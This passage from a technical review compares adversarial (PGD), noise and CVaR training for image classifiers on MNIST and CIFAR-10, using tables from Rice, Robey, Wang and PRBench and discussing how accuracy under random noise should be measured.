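| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |

On MNIST, PGD training lowered the average loss by 9% and the worst-case loss by a factor of 43. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average loss by 62% while cutting the worst-case loss by a factor of 13. PGD training can therefore make a network perform worse under random noise from the same ball it was trained on. Noise training gave the lowest average loss on both datasets but did little to reduce the worst-case loss, which on CIFAR-10 was still 14.2, ten times that of PGD training.

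PGD training overtakes standard training on CIFAR-10 between q = 1 and q = 10, and noise training between q = 10 and q = 100. On MNIST, it is ahead of standard training at q = 1 and overtakes noise training before q = 10. So even on CIFAR-10, a user who gives moderate extra weight to high-loss perturbations in the ball would prefer PGD training to standard training.

High losses in a standard network occupy almost none of the ball's volume. By Markov's inequality, the share of the ball with a loss of at least c is at most (‖L‖_q / c)^q. The standard network's average ‖L‖_q on CIFAR-10 is 4.991 for q = 1,000. For an image with that value, losses of 10 or more fill at most about one part in 10³⁰² of the ball. Even if path sampling has missed some of the high losses, random draws have no realistic chance of finding them.

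The worst-case column is based only on the perturbations PGD found. The true worst-case figure for the PGD-trained MNIST network is probably above 0.27 if it learned thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' network.

Another experiment supports the idea that the gap comes from the number of dimensions. Rice and colleagues flipped, rotated, resized and cropped CIFAR-10 images, which takes only a handful of parameters instead of 3,072 pixel changes. On the first 1,000 test images, the standard network had an average loss of 0.45, almost the same as under pixel noise. But 500 random draws came much closer to the worst case, with an estimate of 3.9 at q = 1,000 against a highest observed loss of 5.6, compared with 1.2 and 18.1 for pixel noise. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 5.6 came from sampling instead of a gradient attack, but the difference is large. Training on random perturbations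 also protected better with fewer parameters to sample, lowering the worst-case loss by 64%, compared with 22% for noise training inside the pixel ball.

### Errors or lower confidence on CIFAR-10

PGD training could have raised the average loss on CIFAR-10 because the network makes more mistakes, gives lower probabilities to correct answers, or both. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so the average loss corresponds to the geometric mean of those probabilities. That mean fell from 0.64 with standard training to 0.48 with PGD training.

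Noise explains very little of the increase. The PGD-trained network's loss rises only from 0.733 at q = 1 to 0.743 at q = 100, so it must be nearly constant over most of the ball around a typical image. The loss on the clean image, at the centre of the ball, is therefore probably close to 0.73 too. PGD training has flattened the loss almost completely, but at a higher level, which is the risk identified earlier from the quadratic formula.

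The table of losses doesn't separate mistakes from low confidence, but accuracies from other networks allow a rough check. PGD training cut the clean accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues by 7.9 and 13.3 points. If the network here lost a similar share, each new mistake would have to add between 2.1 and 3.5 to the loss to explain the whole rise of 0.28. The network would then have to give the correct class a probability of only 3% to 12% on images that a standard network labels correctly with near certainty.

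PGD-trained networks are rarely that confident when they are wrong. They typically misclassify about half of the attacked images at this radius, and the average loss under attack is 1.41, so the average loss per misclassified image is at most about 2.8, even though the perturbation was chosen to maximize the loss. Without an attack, the loss on most of these images should be lower. New mistakes therefore probably explain only part of the rise, and lower confidence on correctly labelled images probably explains much of the rest.

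The network's confidence is plausibly low because PGD training uses only attacked images, many of which the network gets wrong. Confident wrong answers greatly increase the training loss, so moderate probabilities keep it down. But these probabilities are too low for clean or randomly perturbed images, where the network is right far more often. If that is the cause, multiplying the network's logits by a constant greater than one would lower the average loss without changing any labels. It would also raise the loss on attacked images that the network gets wrong. A 62% higher average loss therefore doesn't mean 62% more errors, and only accuracy under random perturbations can show how many labels change.

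### Training for the middle of the scale

Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to minimise the q-norm itself. They estimated it during training with either 50 random draws per image or 25 path samples of two steps each.

| Training objective on MNIST | q = 1 (average) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst case (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
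| Random draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path sampling, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| Path sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |

Path sampling with q = 1,000 gave the best result in every column. Its average loss was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for the network trained on the average loss, so concentrating on harder perturbations seems to help on ordinary ones too. At q = 10, its loss was 0.045, slightly lower than the 0.048 from PGD training. From q = 100 upwards, PGD training was clearly better, and its worst-case loss was about a sixth of path sampling's.

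Better sampling did not always lower the loss. With q = 10, random draws gave a lower loss than path sampling in every column except q = 1,000, probably because 25 short steps are too few for the particle to settle. With larger exponents, path sampling gave the lower loss. Raising q from 10 to 1,000 made little difference in the random-draw networks because fifty draws contain so few high losses.

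On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found training at large q difficult because a reasonable estimate of the norm needs many samples. Each sample requires several gradient computations, and the step size and the strength of the random push need careful tuning. They left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

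## 2021 to 2026: accuracy on most perturbations, and training for it

Rice and colleagues measured a 62% increase in average loss after PGD training on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't determine how many labels change under random noise. Several groups have since measured accuracy directly. They have also looked for training methods that protect against most perturbations in the ball without the loss of clean accuracy that comes with protecting against all of them.

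### Noise training

The simplest method is to add one random perturbation from the ball to each training image and then update the weights as usual. Others had long trained on noisy images to reduce overfitting. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) proposes the method for perturbations that no adversary chooses, and derives it from the goal of minimising the average loss in the ball. The gradient from a single random draw is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that average loss, so noise training needs no inner search and takes no longer than standard training.

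They give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. Worst-case training might make it fully robust on 80% of scans but let noise fool it often on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth also changed what counts as an error by comparing each prediction with the true label. An earlier measure for single images counted how often noise changes the prediction, so a network that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. One noise sample per test image is often enough, because the sampling errors cancel over a large test set. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

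The table gives their test results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. They state the radii in rescaled units, which correspond to about 8/255 and 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | Random noise, 8/255 | Random noise, 0.1 | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
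| Noise, 0.1 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

The PGD-trained network was 1.3 points less accurate than the standard one under noise inside the ball it trained on, but 28.5 points more accurate under noise about three times as large. Noise training was about four points more accurate than PGD training at either radius, but only when the training noise matched the test noise. Training on the smaller noise gave 76.0% accuracy under the larger noise, and training on the larger noise lowered clean accuracy by five points. PGD training took about six times as long, but it gave at least 86% accuracy at both noise levels without any information about them.

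On MNIST, noise training often cut the error rate under noise by more than a factor of ten. Larger training noise again improved protection against large noise but lowered clean accuracy. The noise distribution mattered less. A network trained on Cauchy noise, which includes occasional very large changes, also did reasonably well under uniform noise.

### Training on the worst draws

Noise training minimises an average, whereas tail accuracy counts an image only if the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1−ρ of the points in its perturbation ball. Robey and colleagues, who proposed the measure, test each image with 100 random draws, so at ρ = 0.01 an image passes with at most one error. Because the draws are random, an image with errors on exactly 1% of its ball passes 74% of the time, and one with errors on 3% still passes 19%.

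Tail accuracy has no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute loss. The direct counterpart is a quantile, the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbation ball. The quantile is hard to minimise because it is neither smooth nor convex, so Robey and colleagues use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the largest share ρ of the losses. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

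Suppose ten random perturbations of an image give eight losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. The average loss is 0.48 and the highest is 3. At ρ = 0.2, the quantile is 0.1, because only two of the ten losses are higher. CVaR is the average of those two losses, which is 2. Increasing the highest loss would increase CVaR but not the quantile.

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold α:

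CVaR = min over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × average over δ of max(L(x + δ, y) − α, 0) ].

In the example, any α between 0.1 and 1 gives the minimum of 2. The training algorithm draws 20 perturbations of each image. It raises α if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it and lowers α if fewer do. It repeats this several times with new draws, then updates the weights using only the draws whose losses exceed α. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, whereas PGD searches a loss with many peaks.

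Larger values of ρ in training tended to give higher tail accuracy, even though a small ρ concentrates on the worst draws. Robey and colleagues suggest that training may be unstable at small ρ. They chose ρ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, although ρ is a share and so shouldn't exceed 1. When ρ is 1 or more, the update rule for α can never raise α, so α falls until every draw counts. The weight update then averages the gradient over all the draws and divides it by ρ, which amounts to noise training with 20 draws per image and smaller steps. If cross-validation favoured these values, the results are due more to the number of draws than to any focus on the worst ones.

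### Why a small tolerance can remove most of the cost

Robey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to ignore a small part of the ball. In their artificial task, two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. Perturbations come from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, and the classifier is linear.

An attacker can move a point across the boundary if it is closer than ε. Random perturbations cross the boundary more than a share ρ of the time only if the point is closer than about

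v = ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. The √d is the factor that Fawzi and colleagues found between random and worst-case directions.

Suppose the classes are equally common, μ has length 2, and ε is 1. The best classifier has 2.3% clean error and 15.9% worst-case error. With 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, v is 0.042 and 2.5% of examples fail. Lowering ρ to one in a million raises the failure rate only to 2.8%. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the failure rate and the best clean error shrinks like 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not depend on d.

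When the classes are equally common, this gap involves no loss of clean accuracy, even with worst-case training, because the same classifier is best for all three scores. When one class is more common, worst-case training raises clean error. If nine in ten examples belong to one class, the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy assigns more points to that class, and clean error rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. At ρ = 0.01, the change is negligible.

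The theorem describes the best linear classifier for simple data, and networks trained on photographs can behave differently. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.4% clean accuracy but 79.2% tail accuracy at ρ = 0.01.

### Robey and colleagues' results

They used a small convolutional network for MNIST at radius 0.3 and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The accuracies in the table are shares of the whole test set.

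| Dataset and training | Clean | Random noise | Tail, ρ = 0.1 | Tail, ρ = 0.01 | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.37% | 98.82% | 97.96% | 96.66% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, noise | 99.42% | 99.13% | 98.46% | 97.30% | 5.23% |
| MNIST, PGD | 99.16% | 99.10% | 99.05% | 98.34% | 94.45% |
| MNIST, CVaR | 99.32% | 99.25% | 99.27% | 98.54% | 26.03% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
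| CIFAR-10, noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 86.35% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10, CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered random-perturbation accuracy from 91.3% to 84.2% but raised tail accuracy at ρ = 0.01 from 79.2% to 82.3%. At ρ = 0.05, standard training was ahead, with 84.2% against 82.9%. The PGD-trained network makes more errors under random noise, but mostly on images it misclassifies almost everywhere in the perturbation ball. The standard network's errors are spread over more images, with fewer on each, and each of those images counts as a failure under a strict tolerance.

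CVaR training lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy and had the highest tail accuracy, 88.6%. That is 5.7 points above another adversarial method in the comparison, which reached 82.9%, although Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over all other methods. The lead over PGD training does exceed six points. A PGD attack reduced the CVaR-trained network's accuracy to 0.7%, so it has almost no protection against an attacker.

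On MNIST, PGD training raised random-perturbation accuracy from 98.8% to 99.1% and tail accuracy at ρ = 0.01 from 96.7% to 98.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. CVaR training did slightly better on all three measures, with tail accuracy 0.2 points higher, but PGD training gave much higher accuracy under adversarial attack.

The noise-training baseline for CIFAR-10 looks wrong. Noise training had almost no effect in these experiments, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that it raised accuracy under noise by three points. CVaR's advantage over plain noise training on CIFAR-10 may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

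### PRBench and the images it leaves out

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a much more favourable view of PGD training. Their benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 networks trained with 13 methods on seven datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and usually by more than methods designed for noise do. They offer the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for those noise-specific methods, but don't consider them obsolete.

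For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report 97.64% accuracy under uniform noise at 8/255 after standard training, 99.12% after noise training and 99.63% after PGD training. At radius 0.08, the figures are 76.19%, 90.92% and 97.89%. PGD training gives the highest accuracy at both radii, whereas in the two earlier studies it gave lower accuracy than standard training at 8/255.

The difference arises because Zhang and colleagues average only over test images that the network labels correctly without noise. This excludes 515 of the 10,000 images for the standard network and 1,617 for the PGD-trained one. They also write that for adversarially trained networks, more than 97% of test samples are classified correctly under more than 99% of random perturbations. For the PGD-trained network the figure is 98%, but this counts only the 8,383 images it labels correctly without noise. Over the full test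 set, it is about 82%.

Multiplying PRBench's scores by clean accuracy rescales them to the whole test set. The table shows the results for uniform noise. Apart from clean accuracy, its figures are calculated from PRBench's published scores and do not appear in PRBench.

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Tail, ρ = 0.01, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% | 85.2% |
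| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% | 89.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% | – |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.2% |

At 8/255, PGD training now comes last, nine points below standard training and ten below noise training. At 0.08, it is ten points above standard training. Linear interpolation puts the crossover near 0.055, or 14/255. The true crossover is probably a little higher, because the standard network's accuracy falls faster as the noise grows. PGD training at 8/255 therefore beats standard training on uniform noise only once the noise radius is nearly twice the training radius.

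The crossover with the network trained on uniform noise is near 0.09. The network trained on Gaussian noise is still level with PGD training at 0.12. Gaussian noise with a nominal radius of 0.08 harms the standard network about as much as uniform noise at 0.1. The Gaussian-trained network therefore in effect trained on stronger noise, which probably explains much of its advantage at large radii.

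These products slightly understate accuracy under noise, because PRBench's scores exclude images the network misclassifies without noise, and noise sometimes corrects those mistakes. This is unlikely to change the order of PGD and standard training. At 8/255, noise would have to correct more than half of the PGD-trained network's mistakes to reverse the order, and at 0.08 the standard network would stay behind even if noise corrected all of its mistakes. The crossover with uniform-noise training is less certain, because correcting about a fifth of the PGD-trained network's mistakes would bring it level with the noise-trained network at 0.08. Direct measurements by Wang, Webb and Rainforth show a similar pattern, with the standard network slightly ahead of the PGD-trained one at 8/255 and far behind at 0.1.

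The crossover also depends on the network. PRBench includes five vision transformers that started from pretrained weights. By the same calculation, standard training is ahead of PGD training for all five at 0.08 and 0.1. For the largest, standard training is still ahead at 0.12, with 86.7% against 85.6%.

### Why the order of tail accuracies changes

At ρ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues reported higher tail accuracy for PGD training (82.3%) than for standard training (79.2%). The tail accuracies calculated from PRBench's scores are in the opposite order, at 82.2% for PGD training and 85.2% for standard training.

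Zhang and colleagues attribute a discrepancy to the denominator, because they found that Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the network misclassifies without noise. But multiplying by clean accuracy already corrects for this. The only images still treated differently are those that the network gets wrong without noise and right on 99% of the ball, which should be very rare. Including them could only raise Robey and colleagues' figures, so it cannot explain why their figure for standard training is the lower one.

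The two PGD-trained networks agree to within 0.2 points, so the reversal comes from the standard networks. These have nearly the same clean accuracy, but 84% of the correctly labelled images pass the test in one study and 90% in the other. Both studies used a ResNet-18 with the same initial learning rate, weight decay and radius, and 100 draws per image, but their training schedules differed. Robey and colleagues trained for 115 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 55, 75 and 90, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut it at epochs 75 and 90. It is unclear whether this explains the gap. Standard training doesn't control a network's behaviour under noise, so small changes in the recipe, or a different random start, might change that behaviour a lot.

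PRBench's other networks suggest that, for convolutional networks at this radius and tolerance, standard and PGD training are so close that which one scores higher depends on the network. The same calculation for a WideResNet-28-10 gives 83.6% for standard training and 84.9% for PGD training, the same order as in Robey and colleagues' results. For VGG-19, an older design without shortcut connections, it gives 82.0% for standard training and 78.8% for PGD training. On the ResNet-18, uniform-noise training does better than both, with 89.4%.

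### Two different results for CVaR training

PRBench's version of CVaR training gave very different results from the original. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 93.8% in the original and 89.9% in PRBench. Tail accuracy at ρ = 0.01 was 88.6% in the original, and PRBench's score implies 83.2%. Accuracy was 0.7% under PGD in the original and 41.8% under ten-step PGD in PRBench.

The training value of ρ could explain this. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy, which they took as evidence that their method spans the range from average to worst case. PRBench's network has higher accuracy under attack and lower clean accuracy than theirs.

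PRBench's results cast doubt on that reading. Doubling the PGD steps to 20 reduced accuracy from 41.8% to 33.5%, and both AutoAttack and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that maximises a different loss reduced it to zero. Training had made the cross-entropy gradient a poor guide for the attacker without making the network robust. The rise that Robey and colleagues saw at small ρ might have had the same cause, since they also attacked with PGD.

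The two papers also differ on how much computation CVaR training needs. Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less than adversarial training. In PRBench, an epoch of CVaR training took 61 seconds, compared with 30 for ten-step PGD training and three for standard or noise training.

### MNIST, where the gain is nearly free

The choice of denominator hardly matters on MNIST, because every method labels about 99% of the clean images correctly. The table again shows whole-test-set figures for uniform noise, calculated from PRBench's scores for a small convolutional network. The AutoAttack column gives PRBench's figures unchanged.

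| Training (MNIST) | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 | Radius 0.45 | Tail, ρ = 0.01, radius 0.3 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.6% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 99.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 99.35% to 99.15% and improved every other score. "For free" fairly describes the gain in accuracy under uniform noise inside the ball here. Training on noise gave almost the same protection against random noise, but none against AutoAttack.

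At large radii, the result depends on the kind of noise. Under Gaussian noise with a nominal radius of 0.45, the scores imply that accuracy is lower after PGD training (89.7%) than after standard training (91.9%). A likely cause is the brightness thresholds that PGD-trained MNIST networks learn, which Ford and colleagues had blamed for a larger accuracy drop under unbounded Gaussian noise.

### The gap between training and test images

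Zhang and colleagues also found a smaller gap between training and test accuracy after noise training than after PGD training. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.0 points higher on training images than on test images after PGD training. Under random noise at 8/255, the gap was 11.4 points after PGD training, 6.2 after standard training and 4.8 after noise training. They attribute this to the training objective, which is smoother when it averages over random perturbations than when it takes the maximum.

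PRBench can't have calculated the random-noise gaps with its usual denominator. The PGD-trained network scored 99.63% on test images, so a gap of 11.4 points would mean a training score of 111%. The gaps make sense if they cover all images. Adding 11.4 points to the calculated test score of 83.5% gives 94.9% on training images, and the same calculation gives 98.9% for the standard network.

On this reading, most of the 11.4-point gap has little to do with noise. Noise at 8/255 changes few of the PGD-trained network's answers, so its gap under noise must be close to its gap in clean accuracy. The same failure to generalize to new images then lowers its accuracy both with and without noise. On MNIST, the random-noise gap was 0.6 points after PGD training, 0.7 after noise training and 1.0 after standard training.

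### Adversarial training aimed at random noise

A newer method, AT-PR, uses PGD to improve accuracy under random noise. Random noise is more likely to hit a large region of errors than an isolated adversarial example, so AT-PR targets perturbations deep inside large regions. For each training image, it runs PGD from several starting points to get candidate perturbations (five in PRBench's tests), then follows the gradient from each candidate to the nearest decision boundary. It trains on the candidate farthest from its boundary, which should lie in the largest region of errors, to shrink the region that random noise is most likely to hit.

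Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant of PGD training called KL-PGD. It finds perturbations with the attack from TRADES, which doesn't use the correct label, and then trains on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The figures in the noise and tail columns are for the whole test set, calculated from PRBench's scores for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Random noise, 8/255 | Random noise, 0.08 | Tail, ρ = 0.01 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
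|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 82.2% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 44.01% | 160 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 44.77% | 27 |

AT-PR is about 2.5 points more accurate than PGD training on clean and noisy images and 2.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack, and it takes five times as long to train. Zhang and colleagues see this as a better balance between the measures. But KL-PGD, which they introduced mainly to separate the effects of the attack and the training loss, beats AT-PR in every column, so AT-PR's candidates and boundary searches don't seem worth the computation on this network. Nearly all of the gain under noise comes from higher clean accuracy, since all three networks keep more than 99% of their correct answers at 8/255.

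Neither method is as accurate as noise training inside the ball, where the calculated accuracy is 93.3%. Both are useful mainly when the noise may be larger than expected or an attacker may be present.

### Which images should count

Zhang and colleagues argue for leaving misclassified images out of the denominator because a network that stays wrong under noise is only "robustly wrong" and shouldn't get credit for stability. They cite earlier work that gives a misclassified image a robustness of zero. That is a good reason not to reward wrong answers, but it doesn't justify excluding the images. Scoring an image as zero lowers the average, as multiplying by clean accuracy does, while excluding it removes the penalty for misclassifying it.

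As an extreme example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog is right on 10% of the test set, and noise never changes its prediction. It would score 100% on PRBench's measure but 10% on the whole test set. A similar flaw led Wang, Webb and Rainforth to compare predictions with the true label.

The narrower denominator is still useful to someone who has already chosen a network and knows its clean accuracy, because it separates the errors that noise adds from those the network makes anyway. It also shows that PGD training makes correct answers more stable, which an average over all images can hide. No information is lost if clean accuracy is reported alongside it, because the reader can multiply the two.

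This score is a poor basis for choosing between networks, because each network is scored only on the images it labels correctly. The 8,383 images that the PGD-trained network gets right are probably easier on average than the 9,485 that the standard network gets right. A fairer comparison of stability would use only the images that both networks label correctly. Estimating how many answers will be right in use requires the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues use the whole test set for accuracy under attack, so the attack and noise scores in their tables have different denominators.

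In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026), Wang, Zhang and three colleagues, all of whom also worked on PRBench, use a definition that averages over all images. They object that earlier tests use convenient uniform or Gaussian noise, although the real distribution is rarely known and the wrong choice can understate the risk. They propose reporting the lowest accuracy over a set of possible noise distributions, and they estimate it by training a mixture of Gaussians to cause as many errors as it can within the ball.

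This score is no higher than the accuracy under any single distribution in the set and no lower than worst-case accuracy. How close it is to worst-case accuracy depends on which distributions the set includes. If the set is unrestricted, it includes distributions that always produce the most damaging perturbation for each image, so the score equals worst-case accuracy.
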